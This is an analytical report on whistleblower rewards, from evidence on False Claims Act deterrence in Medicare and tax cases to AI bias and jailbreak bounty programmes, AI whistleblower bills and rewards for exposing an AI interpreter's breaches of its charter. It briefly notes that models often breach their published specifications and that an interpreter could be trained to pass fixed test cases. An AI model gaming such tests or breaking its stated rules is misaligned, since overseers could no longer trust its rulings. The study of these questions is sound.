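Overall, each dollar of settlements appears to have saved Medicare another ten dollars, but 92 percent of the savings came from the first group. The other three groups together saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion.

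In that first group, Medicare paid hospitals a fixed amount for each diagnosis, plus an "outlier" payment for exceptionally expensive patients. Hospitals could lower the threshold for outlier payments by manipulating their reported costs. A whistleblower sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, in November 2002, and Tenet later settled for $788 million without admitting guilt. Outlier payments across all hospitals fell by more than half from around $500 million a month. Most of that fall must have come from hospitals that no one had sued.

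### How far to trust the $19 billion

The size of the saving depends on how fast outlier payments would have grown if no one had sued. Leder-Luis forecasts that they would have kept rising in roughly a straight line for another five years. Under simpler assumptions, he finds that the saving from the four groups would be $5.56 billion if all the disputed spending had stayed flat, or $13.7 billion if it had continued along its earlier trend. Another version of the synthetic control, which removes changes common to all the spending in a given month, gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest of these estimates is almost three times the settlements, so the finding that deterrence exceeded recoveries is much firmer than the $19 billion figure.

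A change in Medicare's rules could also explain some of the fall. Leder-Luis describes the formula that hospitals exploited as the one in force before 2004, which suggests that it changed little more than a year after the Tenet suit. The whistleblower deserves some of the credit if the scandal prompted officials to change the formula. But if they would have changed it anyway, the method overstates how much the lawsuits saved.

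In the comparison spending, much of the weight fell on payments that were later the subject of fraud cases themselves, such as extra money for hospitals with many poor patients. Leder-Luis regards this as a strength, because unchecked fraud is a good guide to how other unchecked fraud would have grown. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that different kinds of fraud grow in similar ways. Some schemes may stop growing sooner because hospitals run out of patients or become unwilling to take more risk.

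To see whether the gaps could be due to chance, he ran the same procedure on each comparison series as if a whistleblower had targeted it. The gap for outlier payments was larger than in any of these placebo tests. However, he names only five broad types of payment of comparable size, so having the largest gap is weaker evidence than it sounds. For the spine procedure, 4 of 30 placebo series showed a fall at least as large. The results for the emergency admissions are stronger, because each of the five largest defendants showed a bigger fall than at least 93 of 100 placebo groups.

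The choice of cases limits conclusions about the Act as a whole. Leder-Luis started with 325 press releases about Medicare whistleblowers, sorted the usable ones into 54 groups, and kept the four that had settlements above $100 million and that he could trace in the payment data. All four were successes, but in his wider data only 36 percent of completed health care suits recovered anything, and the median settlement was $1.5 million. A suit that a relator drops after two years probably deters very little, but the company still has to pay its lawyers.

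Two of his choices make the estimate too low, though. He left out any savings after the fifth year, and he did not count people who abandoned some other fraud because they saw Tenet pay.

The cost to the government was small in comparison. Leder-Luis's deliberately high estimate is that the federal government spent at most $108.5 million on health care whistleblower suits in 2018. The emergency admissions group alone saved about $240 million a year, so the Act plausibly pays for itself even without the outlier case. This comparison excludes relators' and defendants' legal fees and what honest hospitals spend on checking their bills.

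Lawsuits also have to be better than the alternatives. The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Regulate Before or Litigate After* describes research on requiring providers to get approval in advance for Medicare ambulance rides. Companies that offered only a few non-emergency rides seem to have stopped, apparently because learning the approval process was not worth the trouble. Lawsuits spare most honest providers that burden because they focus on suspected fraud, but the government may have been paying for years by the time anyone suspects it.

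### When the spending that stops was useful

Medicare gains from spending less only if patients did not need the care they lost. This can be hard to judge, as the Botox suits show. Medicare covered Botox for approved uses, such as neck spasms. Whistleblowers alleged that the manufacturer, Allergan, had promoted it for headaches and told doctors to enter codes for approved conditions. Allergan settled for $600 million. About two months later, the federal drug regulator approved Botox for migraines, and spending on it continued to rise.

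The whistleblowers may still have been right about the law. According to their complaint, Allergan knew when it promoted the drug that it lacked the evidence to support approval. But if the suits had led doctors to stop prescribing Botox, the method would have shown a large saving, partly because patients lost a treatment that the regulator was about to approve.

Leder-Luis checked patients' health only for the spine procedure and found no evidence of harm. There was little reason to expect any, because the dispute was about where the hospital performed the procedure, not whether the patient should have it.

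Emergency admissions are a harder test, since sending home someone who should have stayed can be fatal. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) examined all Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019, using differences in when lawsuits reached hospitals to estimate the suits' effects. The suits lowered the share of emergency patients admitted by 3.6 percentage points, and death rates did not rise. They estimate that Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years.

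That figure is close to the $1.22 billion in the earlier study, which is reassuring because the methods differed. But the studies cover the same kind of lawsuit and probably some of the same hospitals, so they should not count as two independent successes. Mortality is also a crude measure, because it misses the harm to a patient who goes home, suffers for a week and comes back.

Background evidence makes it more believable that many of these admissions were unnecessary. Penn LDI's *For-Profit Hospitals Admit at Higher Rates From Emergency Departments Than Nonprofits* reports evidence of software that made it easier to admit a patient than to discharge one, and of hospital chains that pressured or fired doctors who missed admission targets. Several chains paid a total of $419 million to settle such claims between 2014 and 2018, although they may have settled partly to avoid the cost of a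 trial.

Howard and McCarthy (2021), in *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care*, address the problem of useful care more directly by estimating the change in unnecessary implants. The Justice Department had investigated hospitals for billing Medicare for heart defibrillators patients did not need. Using Florida data, Howard and McCarthy estimate that the investigation reduced unnecessary implants by 22 percent. They estimate national savings of $2.7 billion over ten years, almost ten times the $280 million in settlements. This is the best support for a high ratio of deterrence to recoveries because it does not depend on the outlier payments.

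### Separating the reward from the lawsuit

A government investigation produced the fall in defibrillator implants, and officials can start an investigation without paying anyone. Leder-Luis also cites David Becker and colleagues (2005), who found that extra enforcement by state investigators reduced fraudulent treatment under Medicaid without harming patients. Evidence that lawsuits deter fraud therefore does not prove that rewards do, because rewards matter to the extent that they bring out cases the government would have missed. Leder-Luis says explicitly that he measures what particular cases achieved within the existing system, not what would happen without it.

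A law that introduces a reward provides a better test. In 2010 New York extended its False Claims Act to corporate income tax. *The Deterrence Effects of Tax Whistleblower Laws*, by Lee, Ng and colleagues, compares companies exposed to the new law with similar companies in neighbouring states. Texas McCombs' *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, a university account of the research, reports that the exposed companies' effective state tax rates rose by 7.1 percent on average, which would take a company from 5 percent of its income to almost 5.4 percent. Among the companies that had avoided tax most aggressively, rates rose by 34.9 percent. The state gained about $281 million a year.

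Several details suggest that companies were reacting to the threat of whistleblowers. The effect was larger in companies that granted fewer stock options, where employees had less to lose if the share price fell. Companies made less use of well-known avoidance schemes, such as routing profits through pairs of Irish subsidiaries. They changed their behaviour both when the law passed and when the state announced cases against other companies. In one of those cases, the telephone company Sprint paid $330 million in 2018, and the whistleblower received $63 million.

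The companies that could most easily relocate cut the number of their establishments in New York and avoided as much tax as before. Aruhn Venkat, one of the researchers, thinks the extra tax from the companies that stayed probably made up for these losses.

New York's law offered whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the tax recovered. It also protected them from retaliation and made companies pay the whistleblowers' legal fees, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Some tax avoidance is also legal, so a company that gives up a lawful arrangement for fear of a lawsuit increases the state's revenue without any reduction in wrongdoing.

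Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties. The commission, not the whistleblower, brings the case. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies that the programme exposed to paid whistleblowers for the first time with companies already exposed through state false claims laws. Accounting fraud fell more among the newly exposed companies. This suggests that a scheme that cannot give outsiders the power to sue can still deter fraud by rewarding them for information.

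### Who brings good cases

In Leder-Luis's health care data, the number of successful suits by relators reached about 75 a year by 1995 and then barely changed. Relators kept filing many more suits, but most came to end in dismissal. The amount recovered each year still rose, from $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, including $1.5 billion from one settlement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

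This pattern partly matches one warning sign of a failing scheme, which is that filings rise while successful claims do not. A defender of the Act could answer that the extra filings are necessary to find a few enormous frauds, since nobody knows in advance which complaint will expose the next Tenet. That answer would be more convincing if the same kind of relator brought both the large successes and the growing number of weak suits.

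Recent filings suggest that they increasingly do not. Albritton counts 798 of the 1,297 suits in 2025 as outside health care and defence, and TAF Coalition attributes almost all of the recent growth to that group. This fits the earlier evidence that data miners account for most of the rise. According to Saul Ewing's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Solicits More Qui Tam Filings*, the Justice Department says that data miners' cases succeed less often than those it starts itself, particularly when they concern pandemic loans. The comparison favours the department because it can drop a weak lead before it becomes a case. Comparing data miners with insiders would be a better way to judge who deserves a reward.

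The Justice Department has chosen to favour some data miners rather than discourage them all. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) describes a programme called FOCUS, announced on April 30, which gives priority to working with those who use sophisticated methods. WilmerHale thinks the programme is also meant to make data miners more selective about what they file. Unlike an employee who will sue only once, a data miner who hopes to file again has a reason to protect her reputation with the department.

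Engstrom's *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012) gives some support to this approach. Specialist law firms and repeat relators both had results that compared well with those of newcomers. Some of the difference must come from selection, because an established firm can turn away more clients than it accepts. That selection may be as valuable to the public as skill in court. A lawyer who earns nothing from a losing case has to read the evidence before spending years on it, so the firm does screening that the government would otherwise have to do.

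### What a larger reward changes

A relator and her lawyer have to cover their costs from a share of the recovery. If they have an even chance of winning, a 20 percent share and costs of $150,000, they need a recovery above $1.5 million, which is the median health care settlement. With a 30 percent share, they need only $1 million. A larger share therefore brings in smaller cases. It also brings in weaker ones, since at 30 percent they could accept a 33 percent chance of recovering $1.5 million.

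Higher rewards have not obviously lowered the quality of whistleblowers' suits. Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied appeals court decisions that made suits under the False Claims Act more rewarding for whistleblowers. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted speculators, those shares should have fallen.

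One explanation is that insiders with good evidence were staying silent because the risk to their careers was too great. Venkat told Texas McCombs that whistleblowers "do end up being fired fairly often, even though that's illegal". The typical reward is too small to make that risk attractive. In Leder-Luis's data, the median payment in a successful health care case was $250,000, and the median case lasted 2.6 years. A relator with average odds who expected the median payment if she won would value her case at about $89,000, before her lawyer took a share. The bookkeeper in the boiler case, who earns $70,000 a year, would be risking her job for little more than a year's pay, unless she had unusually strong evidence or an unusually large fraud to report.

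Data miners do not risk losing a job, which may be why they are willing to file weaker cases. A legislature that wants more insiders to file could therefore raise the reward for people who lose a job over their evidence, without changing everyone else's share.

A relator's share also illustrates Shavell's point about deterrence, because it grows with the fraud already committed but not with the fraud she prevents. If a company steals $100,000 a year and would never stop on its own, a relator who catches it after one year earns little, although stopping it could save the public millions. Leder-Luis suggests paying whistleblowers part of the savings that follow their suits, but those savings are hard to measure. His own estimates for the same four groups of cases range from $5.56 billion to $27.6 billion, depending on the method. A 1 percent share could therefore be worth $56 million or $276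 million, and the relator and the government would need another lawsuit to settle the amount.

### How private suits change the law they enforce

*Private Enforcement's Pathways* (Engstrom, 2014) examines how an enforcement regime develops over decades and treats private litigants as a source of legal innovation. Lawyers who look for new cases also look for new ways to read the statute, and they can extend it to conduct that legislators had not considered and regulators had not chosen to pursue.

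The Botox and GlaxoSmithKline cases are examples of how much more the Act covers now than it did in the Civil War. A drug company that promotes an unapproved use may never bill the government, but under the newer theory it is responsible for the claims that doctors submit afterwards. Companies could therefore owe triple damages over an entire area of marketing that a health regulator already supervised.

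A specialist firm has good reason to test new readings of the statute. Suppose a reading has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in court and costs $200,000 to test. An employee with a single case worth $300,000 would not try it, because the expected return is only $30,000. A firm that could follow a success with 20 similar cases of the same value would expect $600,000 from them on average. An official who tested the same reading would earn nothing from the later cases, and might have to answer to an agency that disliked the result.

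Innovation of this kind can be valuable when fraud changes faster than the statute. It is more troubling when companies settle before a judge has ruled on the theory, because other companies then adjust to a rule that no court has confirmed. All $1.9 billion in Leder-Luis's study came from settlements, including those in which Tenet and the maker of the spine equipment admitted no guilt, yet billing changed across the country. The size of a settlement reflects what the defendant feared, and a company facing triple damages may pay a large sum to settle a claim it thinks it would probably defeat.

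The possibility of a court ruling still restrains the process. In the Detroit transport case, the Sixth Circuit refused to treat a general promise to obey federal rules as a false claim, and relators in that circuit now have to account for the decision. A theory that only private lawyers believe can last for years, but only until a defendant is willing to contest it before judges who have no stake in the outcome.

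Medicare fraud, tax avoidance and false accounts each cost someone a sum of money, which makes it possible to calculate a reward and to check later whether behaviour changed. The decisive fact is usually hidden in a company's records, so paying an insider can reveal something the enforcer did not know. The Botox suits fit this description least well. The alleged instructions to doctors were hidden, but whether the treatment was worth paying for was a matter of judgement. The regulator soon took a different view on that question, and the measured saving in that case disappeared.

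## Rewards and lawsuits aimed at AI systems today

Someone who shows that an AI system treats people unfairly does not usually recover any money to take a share of. The first proposals to pay for such findings therefore borrowed from computer security, where software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report a flaw to the company instead of publishing or selling it. The company that made the mistake pays the reward and usually decides whether the challenger has earned it.

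### Bounties for outsiders

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers try offering bounties for finding bias and safety problems. They argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and ordinary users had exposed some problems, but others take a lot of work to find, such as the racial bias that researchers uncovered in an algorithm affecting millions of patients.

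The proposal left design questions open, including how much to pay for problems of different severity, who should evaluate reports and when to disclose them. In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly give the company a limited time to respond before going public. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI had no comparable norm. They also warned that a programme with private submissions would give the public little assurance unless the developer had explicit policies for handling those submissions.

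Twitter had already tried the idea by the time *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) repeated it. In 2020, users had complained about Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm. *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* (Kayser-Bril) reports that one user showed it systematically cropping out Barack Obama in favour of a white politician. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the algorithm did not treat everyone equally, and the company began to phase it out.

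In the summer of 2021, Twitter shared the algorithm's code and gave people about a week to find other harms in it (Twitter, 2021). Four named judges scored the entries against a published rubric. According to Tech Brew (2021), the top three entries won $3,500, $1,000 and $500, and two special prizes of $1,000 each brought the total to $7,000.

The winner showed that the algorithm preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Other prizewinners found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script. Communications of the ACM reports that people identified roughly 100 biases, which works out at about $70 each. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that several entries found similar harms, and that the rubric was the most difficult part. It had to be concrete enough to compare entries but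 broad enough to allow for harms nobody at Twitter had thought of.

The trial cost little and found problems, but it was a one-off contest over a tool Twitter was already withdrawing. Kayser-Bril thought the contest mostly showed how powerless regulators were, presumably because outsiders could examine the algorithm only once Twitter chose to let them.

Third parties can also run contests. Humane Intelligence, with support from Google's charitable arm, planned ten bias bounties and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicts which prompts will produce problems such as bias, so the contest rewarded a measuring tool more than a finding about one company's product.

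The developers' programmes of 2025 and 2026 pay more but cover a narrower range of problems. Google's covers flaws such as those that let an attacker steal data or tamper with a user's account, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that multipliers can raise the top award from $20,000 to $30,000. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that fall outside its older security programme, and pays up to $7,500 for these reports, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

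The largest awards are for universal jailbreaks, which are general techniques for getting a model to give answers its rules forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) limit these awards to jailbreaks that elicit dangerous biological information.

| Programme | What it pays for | Who judges | Top award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2021 | Bias and other harms in one algorithm | Four named judges | $3,500 |
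| Google, from October 2025 | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | A Google panel | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| OpenAI safety programme, from March 2026 | Flaws that could cause material harm | OpenAI's staff | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology programme, April to June 2026 | The first universal jailbreak to clear five test questions | OpenAI | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, rules of March 2026 | A new universal jailbreak | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | $35,000 |

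The developers have published few results. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws by October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the total for all its bounty programmes at over $17 million in 2025 alone. Neither OpenAI's announcement of its safety programme nor Anthropic's rules give a total for payments.

Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months on an earlier test. If one of them had won today's top award of $35,000, that would have come to less than $12 per hour worked by the whole group. People presumably also take part because the problem interests them or to build their reputations, but a legislature could not count on those motives for duller work.

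In all four developer programmes, the company decides whether a report earns a reward, whereas a relator under the False Claims Act can take her claim to a judge. Anthropic judges reports at its "sole criteria and discretion" and makes participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even problems it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense when a report could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to defend when a report shows that a model gives biased answers, because a challenger whose claim the company wrongly rejected could not show the evidence to anyone else.

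### Rewards and protection for insiders

Outsiders can test a product, but they cannot easily learn that a company hid a bad test result. A regulator would probably need an employee to report that.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for lessons in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which works with American whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details about each case, and recorded a motive only when they had good evidence for it.

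Money was a motive in 8 of the 30 cases. At least 26 of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, and money might have been the sole motive in only one case. But only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the share motivated by money is weak evidence of what people would do if rewards were generally available. The study also includes only people who came forward and succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent because there was nothing to gain.

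Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the facts were unclear in some cases). At least six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. These figures may be too high for whistleblowers in general, since a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report.

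Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would pay 10 to 30 percent of any penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. They would pay a larger share for AI unless the penalties are very large, because employees of leading developers may be giving up lucrative careers. The reward has to stay below the penalty. Otherwise an employee and her company could break the law together, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and split the profit.

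The evidence that paid tips deter accounting fraud gives this proposal some support, but a reward set as a percentage of the penalty depends on the penalty's size and pays nothing if the misconduct carries no fine. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $1 million in pay by reporting her employer. With a 30 percent share, she would need a penalty of about $3.3 million to break even if she were certain to succeed, and about $6.7 million if she had an even chance.

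The office would also need enough staff to read the tips it receives. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the Commission's whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 employees, is badly understaffed.

American law on AI whistleblowers has focused on protecting them. The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) assessed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support it and want Congress to strengthen it.

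It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffers retaliation could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company could not use a non-disclosure agreement against her or force her into arbitration under a clause she signed earlier.

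Gitau and colleagues identify several gaps:

- A danger counts only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define this, so a company could point to a token response and argue that the worker has no protection.
- The bill does not cover violations of state law, although the states have moved faster than Congress on AI.
- It leaves out people who test a developer's models while working for an outside organisation.
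- It does not mention unvested shares. An engineer who loses a year's salary of $300,000 could recover $600,000, but might still lose shares worth several times as much.

The bill's remedies would repay a worker's losses, as the False Claims Act's protection against retaliation does. They would not give her a share of any penalty, and the bill contains no civil fine to share.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A worker who sues successfully can recover her legal fees, but the state does not pay her for the information.

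### Private suits under AI statutes

People harmed by an AI system can often sue under older laws. For instance, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a private plaintiff has alleged discrimination in decisions made with AI. Legislatures now have to decide whether private people may also enforce the new rules written for AI.

California allows private lawsuits under at least one AI statute. Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human where a user might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. For anyone whose losses are small, the fee award probably matters more than the $1,000.

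Goldberg and Hansen argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* that only government lawyers should enforce any new AI rules. They accept that injured people should be able to sue for compensation under existing law. Both are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, and they wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank.

The best argument made by opponents of private lawsuits over AI systems is that fault can be hard to assign. An error may come from the developer, the business that uses the system or a customer who misuses it, and finding out which can take a long investigation. After investigating, a regulator can tell one company to correct the error and fine another. A private lawyer who earns money from each violation has less reason to investigate first or to let anyone off.

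Lawsuits aimed at AI systems rely heavily on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or similar data without proper disclosure. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation. Cases rose from 9 in the year before that ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential damages of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million per employee.

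Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study of these suits in which the average plaintiff received $506 and the lawyers $11.5 million. This seems to compare one member of a large group with the lawyers for the whole group, which makes the gap less shocking. The White Castle figure is more damaging because it shows the same runaway penalties as the suits over false patent marks.

That is a good argument against awarding per-violation penalties to people who have suffered no harm. It is weaker against California's chatbot law, which requires plaintiffs to have been injured. But that law also sets its minimum damages per violation, and a chatbot can break the same rule many times in one conversation. A legislature copying the law should specify how to count violations or cap total damages.

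Supporters of private enforcement usually reply that public agencies, such as California's labor agency, cannot handle enough cases. If AI cases are as hard to investigate as Goldberg and Hansen say, an attorney general's office will handle even fewer. Goldberg and Hansen cite California's privacy law, under which the state's attorney general reported in 2021 that 75 percent of the companies he notified had corrected their violations. That is a good result, but it covers only the companies he contacted.

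A compromise would give a company a short period to correct a first violation before an injured person can sue, unless the company hid the problem.

Goldberg and Hansen also wrote that state AI bills allowing private suits had failed. Senate Bill 243 is a counterexample, though several legislatures have rejected such suits. In Vermont, for example, legislators considering an AI bill in 2025 began by removing its private right to sue.

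### Bounties for breaking a published specification

Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Someone who showed that a model had violated one of these documents would be doing much the same as a challenger who proves a departure from a charter, but none of the programmes described here offers to pay for this.

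Google's reward programme comes closest to an outright refusal to pay for reports of unwanted model behaviour. It excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues", a term that generally covers models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. Google says a reward programme is not "the right format" for problems with what a model says, and asks people to report them through its products without payment.

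OpenAI's safety programme would pay for some breaches, but only because of their consequences. If an AI agent does something harmful on a user's computer, a report must show that the harm is plausible and material. If an attacker can take control of the agent, the attack must work at least half the time. Someone who notices a model breaking a published rule gets no reward if the breach causes no harm. Anthropic pays for answers that violate its policies, but only if they reveal dangerous biological information and the participant has found a general way to produce them.

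Twitter's contest had a better procedure for this purpose, with a public rubric and named judges. But entrants had to show that the algorithm caused harm. They could not accuse it of breaking published rules, because Twitter had published none for it.

Developers understandably prefer to offer bounties for security flaws. An engineer can check whether an attack exposes a customer's data, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was as honest or balanced as a specification requires. Some rules are precise enough to test, though, and a developer could start by offering bounties for breaches of those.

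The law offers little help in the meantime. The federal whistleblower bill would protect an employee who revealed that a model had departed from its specification, but only if the departure also broke federal law or created a serious danger. Goldberg and Hansen note that state consumer laws already forbid companies from misrepresenting how an AI system performs, so a customer could argue that a published specification is a promise about the product. She would probably have to show that she relied on it and lost something as a result, and the developer could answer that the document states its aims without guaranteeing them.

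## Designing rewards for exposing an AI interpreter's departures from its charter

None of the existing bounty programmes described so far pays for showing that a model broke its published rules, so a community that gave an AI interpreter authority over its charter could not copy one of them.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could use an AI system bound to fixed goals to keep to a chosen set of values for millions of years. A written text preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An AI system could store far more detail and apply it to cases the institution's founders never considered. When a case was unclear, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system, give it the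 facts and follow its judgment. The copy would have had no experiences that could have changed its values.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe internal checks, in which AI systems supervise, test and reset one another. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they warn that one with badly chosen values could be a catastrophe. Rewarding outside challengers for exposing departures from the charter would be useful if the AI systems shared a fault or their operators had tampered with them. But it would also make a bad charter harder to escape, so the community needs a way to amend it.

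Nobody appears to have run a scheme that rewards people for exposing an AI interpreter's departures from its charter. Researchers have measured how often AI models follow written rules, how often AI reviewers disagree and how often they make the same mistakes. The evidence on rewards and screening comes from fraud, tax and civil rights, and applying it to an AI interpreter is an untested analogy. The sums and error rates in the examples below are invented.

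Suppose a town's charter requires the council to give residents 30 days' notice before increasing a charge, and to treat tenants fairly. An AI interpreter settles disputes about both clauses.

### How closely models follow written rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. An AI model wrote prompts to test each statement in a developer's published rules. In the main comparison, the developer's own model answered the prompts and then judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's model complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Google's score is based on 2022 rules for a system called Sparrow, and Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

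OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in its Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial breach counts as much as a grave one. The conversations were also simple, everyday requests, with no attempt to trick the model.

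These rates suggest that people who looked for breaches would find some. They don't predict how often an interpreter would depart from a charter, because ruling on a formal dispute differs from answering a casual request.

Some of the measured breaches came from faults in the rules or mistakes by the AI judges. In its rules, OpenAI told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When some models explained how to perform CPR, the AI judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues thought the judges had followed the letter of the rule at the expense of its spirit. A carelessly designed bounty scheme could have rewarded someone for reporting those answers.

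### What counts as a departure

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) offers a way to separate departures from contested readings. In the paper, a method of interpretation is reasonable if it relies on the text, has a legal or practical justification and involves no contradictory reasoning. A reviewer could apply several reasonable methods to the same case and treat the interpreter's ruling as a departure if nearly all of them rule it out. If the results are split, the reading is contested and the challenger earns no bounty.

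In the town, the interpreter might rule that 10 days' notice was enough because the council sent it by email. No reasonable method of interpretation would let 30 days mean 10, so this ruling departs from the charter. The interpreter might also rule that fair treatment allows landlords to charge dog owners a larger deposit. Reasonable readers would disagree about that, so a challenger should not be paid merely for preferring the other answer.

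Contested readings of a charter may be common. A study by He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five AI models whether various answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. This measure overstates how many cases are truly open, because one model's mistake is enough to break unanimity. If each model made independent mistakes in 10 percent of cases, the five would fail to agree in 41 percent of cases even if every rule were perfectly clear.

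*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence because it examines why judges disagree. Three AI models judged 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, and each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the rules rather than from a judge missing something. In one case, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while another objected that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

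They also found conflicting instructions. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information, so in some cases any answer breaks one of the two rules. If a charter had the same fault, challengers could claim a bounty whatever the interpreter decided. The scheme should treat such a conflict as a defect in the charter, pay a small fixed sum to the first person who reports it, and refer it to whoever can amend the text.

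A charter can reduce these disputes by naming the method its interpreter must use. When He and colleagues told the models which method to apply, disagreement usually fell, although the effect varied by rule. They tested this only on the five rules that had produced the most disagreement.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* contrasts clear rules, which are more transparent in advance, with good judgment applied to each situation. A charter that relied mainly on judgment would leave challengers few departures they could prove. But including only clauses whose breach can be proved would be a mistake, since fairness to tenants may matter more to the town than the length of a notice period. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or drop the demanding ones. A fixed charter is less exposed to this, but the people who amend it would face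 the same pressure.

### Who decides

An interpreter that judged claims against itself would probably repeat the reading in dispute. A human panel or an AI system from a different developer could judge the claims instead, or they could be checked against test cases whose answers people have fixed in advance.

A human panel is slow and expensive, but it can catch errors that AI systems make. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish judges assessed AI models' answers to the qualifying exam for their country's National Appeal Chamber. They found "cardinal errors" even in formulaic statutory interpretation, and one answer looked legitimate until they read it carefully. Newer models may do better. The judges also found AI reliable at spotting missing formal requirements, so an AI system could at least check that each claim identifies a ruling and a clause.

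An AI reviewer could decide thousands of claims a day, but its decisions might depend on how a challenger phrased her claim. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models gave inconsistent answers about the ordinary meaning of legal language when researchers varied the question.

Good advocacy could sway an AI reviewer too. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate wins regardless of the merits. They took 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed, gave AI judges arguments of varying quality for each side, and measured how much the decision depended on who had written the arguments. A community could run the same test on any AI reviewer before appointing it.

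Test cases with fixed answers prevent arguments about the standard after someone has claimed a reward. Each of Guo and Wolfe's conversations comes with a short statement of what compliance requires. A researcher reviewed each statement, and the team checked it against sample answers that people had labelled. But fixed cases cover only situations somebody foresaw, and a developer could train the interpreter to pass them.

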